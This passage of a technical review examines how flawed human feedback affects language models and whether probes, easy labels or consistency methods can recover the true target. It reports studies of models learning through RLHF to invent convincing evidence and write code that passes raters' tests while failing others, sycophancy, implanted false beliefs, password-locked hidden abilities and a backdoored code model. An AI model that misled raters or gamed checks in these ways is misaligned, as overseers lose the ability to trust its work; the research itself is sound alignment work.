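- Random labels taught the model the question and the answer words, but no rule.
- Topic labels answered an unrelated question about the same texts, to control for practice at making judgements.

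Laubrock reports how well the answers rank the texts using d′, a rescaled AUROC:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC}),$$

where z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1, and a reversed ranking gives a negative value. The table shows d′ for the models' own answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Added labels | New news texts | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
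|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The labels changed the models' answers a lot but had little effect on what probes could decode. Probes fitted with correct labels on the local newspaper texts had a d′ of 3.14 in the original model and between 2.93 and 3.14 after fine-tuning. On the chat messages, d′ was 1.42 in the original model and between 1.32 and 1.45 after fine-tuning. These ranges include the models trained on stereotyped and random labels; Laubrock did not probe the models trained on topic labels. The target remained decodable even though the stereotyped labels did not require the model to keep it.

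This is encouraging, but authorship is an unusually easy target to preserve. Word counts alone let a classifier identify authorship in the chat messages with a d′ of 1.73. A network that merely passes information about its input to later layers will keep such a target decodable, as Li and colleagues' fully connected network did with the position of the pink pixel. The training was also light, with about 2,000 judgements and low-rank updates, and the model only partly adopted the formality stereotype. A target that takes several steps to compute might not remain decodable after longer training on an error that the model learns fully.

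The model trained on correctly labelled news is a clear case of a faulty readout. It ranked chat messages worse than chance, although a probe fitted on chat messages still distinguished AI-written from human-written ones. This happened because the features that mark AI-written news tend to mark human-written chat. To check this, Laubrock fitted a probe on news texts in the original model and applied it to the chat messages. The probe also ranked them in reverse, with a d′ of −0.44, and its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with only 0.04 for the model trained on random labels.

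### How ordinary post-training changes the readout

Laubrock also compared six pretrained models with their versions after post-training, the fine-tuning and later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The aim was to see whether ordinary post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses those representations to produce an answer.

Post-training mostly changed how the models turned their internal representations of authorship into answers, and it made those answers worse. Probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper texts and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' answers was often near zero or negative, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average. Probes fitted on a pretrained model still worked on the post-trained model with little loss at the positions of the text itself, but they transferred much less well at the last position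 of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

Laubrock then swapped activations between versions of the same model to locate the change. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, supervised fine-tuning had lowered d′ on textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. At layer 16, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations for the text itself with the pretrained model's did not help (d′ was −0.11), but replacing those for the question and answer cue after the text restored d′ to 0.41. So by the middle of the network, the damage was in how the later positions used the text. In the lower layers, the activations for the text also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

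Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Before post-training, probes on both models separated true from false negated statements perfectly, but the models' answers did not.

| Model | Answers before supervised fine-tuning (d′) | Answers after (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus | −0.88 | 4.54 (the maximum) |

In both pretrained models, a probe fitted on statements without negation ranked false negated statements above true ones. This would happen if the probe detected whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the true negated statements higher.

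The repair sometimes extended beyond the readout. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's layer-12 activations from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained model produced 82% of the improvement. The corresponding peak was between 19% and 45% in the three other models tested. Fine-tuning had therefore changed OLMo 2's representation of the statement into a form that the pretrained model's later layers could already use.

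The training data may explain why the effects differ. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. This is only a correlation, and the training study did not reproduce the decline in authorship judgements caused by OLMo 2's official fine-tuning.

### When the falsehood starts to look true

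In the experiments so far, training changed the models' answers, but probes could mostly still decode the truth. Training can also change a truth probe's output. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that all presented the same false claim as fact. They added as many ordinary web pages to the training data.

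A truth probe fitted on general knowledge questions usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge.

They ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see whether any linear probe could still tell true claims from false ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the model and added 20 non-implanted claims. They then fitted each probe with correct labels on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the one left out. Including true implanted claims prevented a probe from succeeding just by recognising artificial documents.

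| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Usually |

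A probe that detects a falsehood does not prove that the model still represents the truth. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their probes relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected a trace of the training.

The ordinary truth probe can mislead in the other direction. Asserting a falsehood in the prompt also made the probe classify most of the false claims as true, but models given such prompts often abandoned the claim when challenged. A probe classifying a false claim as true is therefore not enough to show that the model has lost the original fact.

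The fine-tuned models held on to most claims more firmly. They largely stuck to these claims even when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. But the old information sometimes remained. One model, trained on the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

If a model represents a falsehood as true, even Christiano and colleagues' direct translator will report the falsehood. Training on raters' errors could in principle have this effect, though ratings differ from thousands of consistent documents about one claim. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on invented conversations. Training only on the assistant's replies, as is standard in fine-tuning, instilled the false claim less strongly than training on documents. Training on both sides of the conversation was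 as effective as training on documents.

### Approval without correctness

Researchers chose the errors in all these experiments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead used ordinary RLHF with imperfect rewards and then asked people to judge the answers on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide which of two options was right. In the second, a model wrote programs, and raters had ten minutes to test them.

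The training rewards were computed automatically rather than given by the hurried raters. For the reading task, they came from two models of human judgement, one trained on evaluations made without a time limit and the other on public comparisons between chatbots. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed two simple tests, which imitated how raters had checked programs in a pilot study.

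| Task and source of rewards | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, public chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the rater's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, correctness improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often, so the flawed rewards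 were the likely cause.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers with a probe. Other researchers had built one from a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was a helpful AI. That probe detected flawed code with an AUROC of 0.993 in a model deliberately trained to write such code after a trigger. Wen and colleagues modified the method to improve it, but on their own models it performed little better than guessing.

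This is weak evidence that the models no longer represented which answers were correct. The probe was not trained on examples of correct and incorrect answers, so it might have missed a representation that a more suitable probe would find. Also, a model that writes flawed code in response to a trigger has to represent the trigger, but these 7-billion-parameter models may often not have represented that their answers were wrong. A stronger test would train probes on correct labels before and after RLHF and compare them on the answers that fooled the raters.

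### Models that agree with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, is easier to study because researchers can add or remove the opinion. Mallen and colleagues consider reliance on human feedback a likely cause. If a model answers correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it, training has not erased the answer, but this does not show whether the activations still carry it while the model agrees with the user.

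Two studies tracked models' answers layer by layer and found no sign that the models first form a correct answer and then overwrite it. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), results with and without a wrong opinion in the prompt diverged around layers 16 to 19, and the models developed a strong preference for the correct answer only without the opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to each layer and which Du and colleagues used on mislabelled sums. After layer 16, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply when the prompt contained no opinion, while the probability of the user's answer rose sharply when it contained a misleading one. The model registered the opinion before it retrieved an answer. Du and colleagues' addition network, by contrast, computed at least part of the correct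 answer before overwriting it.

The logit lens shows only information in the form that the output step uses. On Bob's prompts, probes could recover the truth from the middle layers even though the output was wrong. A comparable test for sycophancy would train a probe for the correct answer on prompts without an opinion, then apply it to prompts with one.

Many probes in this area measure something other than the uncorrupted target. Those in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) predict whether the model is being sycophantic, not which answer is correct. Those in *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predict how strongly a reasoning model leans towards the correct answer or the user's wrong suggestion, and the best one explains 74% of the variation. But the user's suggestion is always wrong in these comparisons, so a probe could do this by measuring agreement with the user, without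 any information about which answer is correct.

Cases where the user is right help to separate agreement from truth. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trains a model against sycophancy by rewarding it for correcting wrong opinions and agreeing with right ones, then tests whether a probe still works on different questions. Because any further training might disturb a probe, the study also gives another copy of the model the same number of updates with no consistent preference to learn. If the model stops repeating users' errors while an unchanged probe for the truth works as well as before, the training probably repaired the readout and left the representation of the truth largely as it was.

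## Recovering the target with trusted labels or a description of the errors

If a model still represents the target, a small amount of correct supervision may be enough to change its answers. That supervision can be clean labels where the raters were wrong, correct answers to easy questions, a few good demonstrations, or only a description of the errors. Each kind can lead to different mistakes.

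### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer is usually a linear classifier on the activations before it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way on data with a misleading feature, then replaced the last layer with one fitted to a small set of correctly labelled examples in which the feature no longer predicted the class. The new layer is in effect a probe that replaces the model's original classifier.

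One of their datasets was MultiNLI, with negation words as the misleading feature. They sorted the sentence pairs into six groups, by class and by whether a negation word was present, and took 613 pairs from each, the size of the smallest group. The new layer therefore learned from about 3,700 pairs, compared with about 206,000 in the original training. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the repair. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy.

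| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mentions of gender, religion or race | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

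The earlier layers were left unchanged after the biased training, so the new last layer could only reweight features that the network already computed. For the bird photographs, the clean examples alone were probably not enough to learn the task. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer. On CelebA the gap was smaller, at 77.8% and 88.3%.

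The networks therefore still had the target's features after the biased training, but they had not always learned them from it. On Waterbirds, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 88.7% with a new last layer and no other training on the birds, while the full procedure without pretraining reached only 53.9%. On CelebA, the pretrained network with a new last layer reached 73.1% and the full procedure without pretraining reached 85.0%, so in that case the biased training supplied much of the network's information about hair colour.

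The training labels in these four datasets were largely correct, and some examples broke the misleading pattern. Raters who follow a rule leave no such exceptions, and the closest test of that case used handwritten digits, coloured so that colour identified the class in every training image. The network scored 0% on its worst group, and training a new last layer raised this to 77.3%. A network trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to their class scored 94.5%.

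The repair failed when the target was much harder than the misleading feature. In one dataset, each image had a simple digit in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer recognised the vehicles about as well as one fitted to a network trained only on the digits (61% accuracy). When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, the new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy.

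The method would also fail if the raters had a second bias that nobody noticed, because someone has to know which features to balance. If the raters favoured long hypotheses as well as avoiding negation, a new layer trained on a set balanced only for negation could still use length. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations.

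People don't need to be experts to find the misleading feature. In *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 26 non-experts looked at a model's correct and incorrect predictions and described in a few words what the failures had in common, taking 2.7 minutes per dataset on average. Software then split the training images by how well they matched the description and retrained the model's last layer to do well on both parts. With each person's best description, worst-group accuracy rose on average from 31.1% to 83.7% on CelebA and from 63.4% to 69.8% on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining on a balanced set reached 90.6% and 78.7%, respectively.

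The participants needed correct labels to see which predictions were wrong, and the retraining reused the original labels. This method works when the labels are correct but unbalanced. If raters had mislabelled every entailed hypothesis containing "not", giving those pairs more weight would reinforce the error.

### Training on easy cases

People can often label easy questions correctly even when they cannot judge hard ones. A model trained on the easy questions might then answer the hard ones correctly too. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured this with a relative of the PGR:

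$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, for a model trained on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. The floor is the model's accuracy before this training, so training that makes the model worse gives a negative score. The PGR can fail to show such a loss, as it did with some chess students.

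With Llama 2 70B, easy questions recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on four question sets, and ten or fewer examples in the prompt were enough. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. Easy questions could be the better choice when hard ones have more label errors. In a test on science questions, a linear probe trained on high-school questions with 10% label errors did better on college questions than one trained on college questions with 20% label errors.

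Larger jumps in difficulty worked less well. For college science questions, examples from eighth-grade tests recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

A newer study is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the past results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

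$$P = \sigma(\theta - \beta).$$

One study divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the easiest tenth of one general-knowledge test improved performance on neighbouring levels, but performance fell quickly in the harder half. When the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large, accuracy was sometimes lower than it had been before this training.

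The two studies use different meanings of "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that school grade and most other human measures barely correlate with difficulty for models, so Hase and colleagues' hard sets probably included many questions that the model found easy. For corrupted feedback, human difficulty matters first because it determines where the labels go wrong. The newer result is a warning about questions that are hard for both people and the model. It may also understate how useful easy labels are, since the models had already been instruction-tuned and some difficulty levels contained fewer than 120 questions.

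The training method also matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small graph problems improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with GRPO did best, but accuracy still fell as the graphs grew.

Training on easy cases fails if people are confident and wrong about the cases they consider easy. For example, a rater who follows the negation rule would not hesitate over a simple sentence like "The woman is not alone." Leaving out all hypotheses with negation words would remove the wrong labels but, as with the human simulator, would not determine which function the model learns. The transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones worked despite this kind of ambiguity, but it may not work for a new error.

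### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Someone with a limited labeling budget has to decide how much to spend on correct labels and how much on cheaper, less reliable ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) assumed that a correct label costs 1 unit and a label from a weak model costs 0.1. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, then on a separate set of correct labels. They ended each stage when performance on held-out labels stopped improving. The table shows the best split they found for each budget, averaged over three question sets.

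| Budget | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A budget of 257 is best split between roughly 1,220 weak labels and 135 good ones. The weak labels come first because they cheaply move the model in the right direction, until more of them add little. The good labels can then correct some of what the model learned from the weak ones. If the order were reversed, the supervisor's errors could undo the effect of the good labels.

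Putting two labelled examples in every prompt as a reminder of the task also raised accuracy, from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65. Whether the labels on these two examples were correct made little difference. Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a broad knowledge test, 256 to 1,024 good labels brought out most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but did not do so reliably for the 8B model.

This approach is weak against rare systematic errors because the good labels may miss them. A random sample of 135 good labels from MultiNLI would contain about one entailed hypothesis with a negation word, far too few to outweigh the wrong labels on the other such examples. Mallen and Belrose also tried buying good labels for the questions the model was least certain about after the first stage, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257. This selection method would also miss the negation pairs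 if the model had learned the rule and applied it confidently.

### Reading when the supervisor is right

Another option is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) have a weak supervisor answer questions with known answers, then train a small network to predict from the supervisor's last-layer activations whether each answer is correct. When the supervisor labels new questions without known answers, they train the student only on the labels that this network rates highest.

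For general knowledge, the network was trained on one multiple-choice test and then evaluated labels on five others. Its AUROC was 0.92, and 98% of the labels it kept were correct. The table compares the percent accuracy of students trained on equal numbers of labels.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo 2 1B, 13B | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
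| Competition maths | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2 1B, 13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In the first chess row, training on the selected weak labels worked better than training on correct ones, mainly because of which puzzles the method selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the weak labels on those puzzles with the official answers, the student still scored 43.6%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but easier puzzles helped only the smaller students. Selection does not always close the gap, as the last row shows.

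A small labelled sample from the new task can help to set the cutoff. If a share r of n selected labels in the sample is wrong, then for a cutoff chosen in advance, the true share of wrong labels is with probability 1 − δ at most

$$r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 4% errors among 500 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 9.5%. It covers only the total error rate, so a rule that corrupts 1% of the labels could pass this check undetected.

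The method requires access to the supervisor's activations, which excludes human raters. It also worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The supervisor's activations must differ between its right and wrong answers, so the network could not detect the errors of a supervisor that applied the negation rule without representing entailment. Even if the network caught every wrong label, the student would have no entailed hypotheses containing "not" to train on and would have to generalise from the other pairs.

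### A few good demonstrations

A model that has learned to imitate a weaker one may still have abilities it no longer shows. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

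On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked models' performance with the password. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, made the locked models better than Llama 7B, but they often stayed far below their performance with the password, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

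Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in other subjects that the locking had covered. Demonstrations from subjects outside the locking data worked poorly.

If nobody can demonstrate good answers but someone can recognise them, reinforcement learning may work instead. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but did much worse on maths when the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, a small model that rarely solves such problems, because there were too few correct answers to reward.

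The password prompts limit what the experiment can show about corrupted feedback because, like Alice's prompts, they made the flawed training favor keeping the model's ability. Fine-tuning may also hide an ability only superficially. In a toy task, models locked from the start of their training still recovered, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards.

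An error that the demonstrators share would survive this method, since their demonstrations would teach it again. An error confined to cases that the demonstrations leave out might also survive. For example, a model that errs only on negation pairs already answers the other pairs correctly, so demonstrations on those other pairs would do little to change it.

### Censored models

Political censorship is a case researchers did not have to create. Several Chinese developers train their open-weight models to avoid or misrepresent topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. If the target is a factually correct answer, this training introduces systematic errors that can be predicted from the topic. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models still had the facts.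 They chose 90 questions from a larger model-generated set and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. A different model then checked the facts.

Fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects was one of the best methods. It raised the share of facts that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stated over ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must already have stored them. Putting 16 of a model's own correct answers to unrelated questions in the prompt also helped, including in much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1.

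Ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, both in the prompt and as training data, so some of the gain probably came from disrupting learned censorship rather than from encouraging honesty.

The models could also identify their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer, presented it as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it almost as well as an uncensored one did. Linear probes also detected false answers about censored topics, although their training examples had nothing to do with those topics. The examples paired identical true statements with an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. The probes did nearly as well as the model's own judgement in the 8-billion-parameter model, and somewhat worse in a larger one.

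No method removed all the false answers. The researchers also favoured questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully over questions it always refused, so the test provides less evidence about facts that a model never reveals. Honesty training also could not recover a fact that the developers had kept out of the pretraining data.

### Describing the evaluator during training

Knowing what errors the raters make can also help during training on their flawed feedback. Loss correction uses this knowledge as a matrix of error rates. A description in words could cover errors that no single matrix can represent.

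Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training prompts and hope that the model will answer accordingly. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named each article's viewpoint in its prompt. At test time, they used the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training.

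An automated judge rated 64.8% of the answers as even-handed after training with labels, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The descriptions therefore helped, and not just by making the prompts longer. But the original model, given the same instruction to be unbiased, scored 82.0% without any training on the biased articles. Training on them without labels lowered the score by 32.2 points, and the labels prevented 15.0 points of that drop, a little under half. The original model refused more often (8.7% of the time, compared with 0.5%). The judge came from the same model family as the writer of the training articles, which may have influenced the scores.

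The second experiment used reinforcement learning. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. The prompt states how suggestible the evaluator is, on a scale s that ran from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. Apart from small adjustments, the rewards were:

| | Model answers "incorrect" | Model answers "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| The user is wrong | 1 | s |
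| The user is right | 0 | 1 or s, whichever is larger |

When s is above 1, a model gets more reward for agreeing with a wrong user than for correcting them. If the values of s are spread evenly, they average 1, and a model that doesn't know s gets the same average reward either way. A model that knows s gets the most reward by correcting wrong users when s is below 1. It has to check the sum to correct them, so the labels make part of an otherwise useless reward favor using the target.

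At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility. False agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without labels, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The model learned to follow the label well in six of the nine runs, but not in the other three. The original model already agreed falsely 47.4% of the time, so the labels reduced an existing fault rather than preventing a new one.

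The approach depends on raters differing in ways someone can describe. If every rater followed the negation rule, the description would be the same in every prompt and the model could ignore it. In the addition task, the feedback still rewarded the truth for nearly half the range of s, which would never happen if all raters shared one rule. A wrong or incomplete description would leave the errors it missed in place.

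### Asking for the error

Inoculation prompting requires less variety. Developers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leave that request out after training. For example, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used training data containing programs that pass the visible tests but fail on other inputs, and changed the training prompts to request such programs. In four settings, the method reduced how much of the unwanted behaviour the model learned without much loss of the wanted skills.

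Wichers and colleagues also found that a request works better if it strongly elicits the behaviour before training. A likely reason is that, as with the truck photos, a label pushes the model harder when the model gives it a lower probability. Suppose a model gives the wrong label "contradicts" a probability of 0.05 for "The woman is not alone". The push towards the error is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. With a prompt to answer "contradicts" whenever there is a negation word, the probability might be 0.9 and the push only 0.1. The model then has little to learn from the wrong label, and most of what it does learn may depend on the instruction.

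For the negation rule, inoculation would require only a sentence stating the rule, without correct labels or raters who avoid the mistake. Evaluation-conditioned training instead relies on inferring good behaviour from a range of flawed evaluators. Harris and colleagues have not yet compared the two methods directly. However, inoculation cannot teach the model the answers that the raters got wrong, so the model must already be able to judge entailment. It also does not protect against a second bias left out of the prompt.

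The unwanted behaviour can also return outside the conditions that developers test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) revisits an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". In standard tests, these models showed less of the broad misbehaviour that training on such code can cause. But GPT-4.1 models trained this way still misbehaved under several other instructions, including harmless ones. A model inoculated against the negation rule could pass a test with the usual prompt, then return to the rule when a user mentions negation.

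## Recovering the target without trusted labels

When questions are beyond the raters' expertise, there may be nobody who can supply correct labels or describe the errors, so the remaining evidence is in the model itself. If pretraining gave the model a good representation of the target, its confident answers may be right where the raters are wrong, and its answers to related questions should be consistent. Several methods use this confidence or consistency to correct flawed labels, or to do without labels altogether. All of them can pick out another feature instead of the target, because other well-represented features can also give confident, consistent answers.

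### Trusting the student's own confidence

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels pulls a strong student towards its supervisor's answer on every example. The OpenAI researchers who studied this also tried adding a pull towards the answer the student already favours:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f}).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f is the student's probability of "yes", and f_w is the supervisor's. f̂ is the student's own answer as a hard label, 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at zero, so the student first learns from the weak labels what the task is. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

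This is the same as training on a blended label, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so f̂ = 1. Plain fine-tuning pushes the student's score by 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. With α = 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the push is +0.025 and the student keeps its answer.

On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the change came from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on.

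The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. It also does not distinguish correct beliefs from wrong ones. If a student has learned the negation rule and gives "contradicts" a probability of 0.9 for "The woman is not alone", both terms of the loss push the student further towards the error. In the test where every prompt included the supervisor's opinion, this loss reached an average PGR of only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

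The researchers also set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", an assumption that suited their balanced datasets. If only 1% of the programs in a dataset were malicious, the same rule would label half of all the programs malicious and train the student to be confident in those labels.

Two simpler methods helped in fewer settings. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. In chess, where students much larger than their supervisors did badly, using a chain of models, each labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, raised the PGR. The chain helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

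### Contrast-consistent search

The confidence loss still starts from the supervisor's labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no labels and looked for truth directly in the activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Each question appears in two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

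$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it. The second term prevents this by pushing one of the two probabilities toward zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputting 0.5 for both gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method separates the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues evaluated it using whichever assignment of true and false to the groups gave the higher accuracy. That requires only one bit of information from the correct labels, but the wrong choice would reverse every answer.

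The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, which covered tasks such as sentiment, inference and common sense. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after an adjustment that balanced "yes" and "no", and a probe fitted with correct labels reached 83.7%. A probe that the method trained on one dataset often worked on others with different answer words, so it was not just learning which word tended to be right.

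In the test closest to corrupted feedback, Burns and colleagues began prompts with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop rather than any imitation of false answers. CCS was also robust only when it used activations from the model's encoder, which reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

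### Truth or whatever stands out?

The negation requirement mattered less than the method's name suggests. Burns and colleagues also tried using the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most (the top principal component). This approach does not enforce consistency, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency requirement cannot single out truth. Take any property h of a question that is either 0 or 1, and let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

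$$\left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

A probe that detects whether the hypothesis contains a negation word would therefore score perfectly on this measure. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it. Which property the probe learns depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

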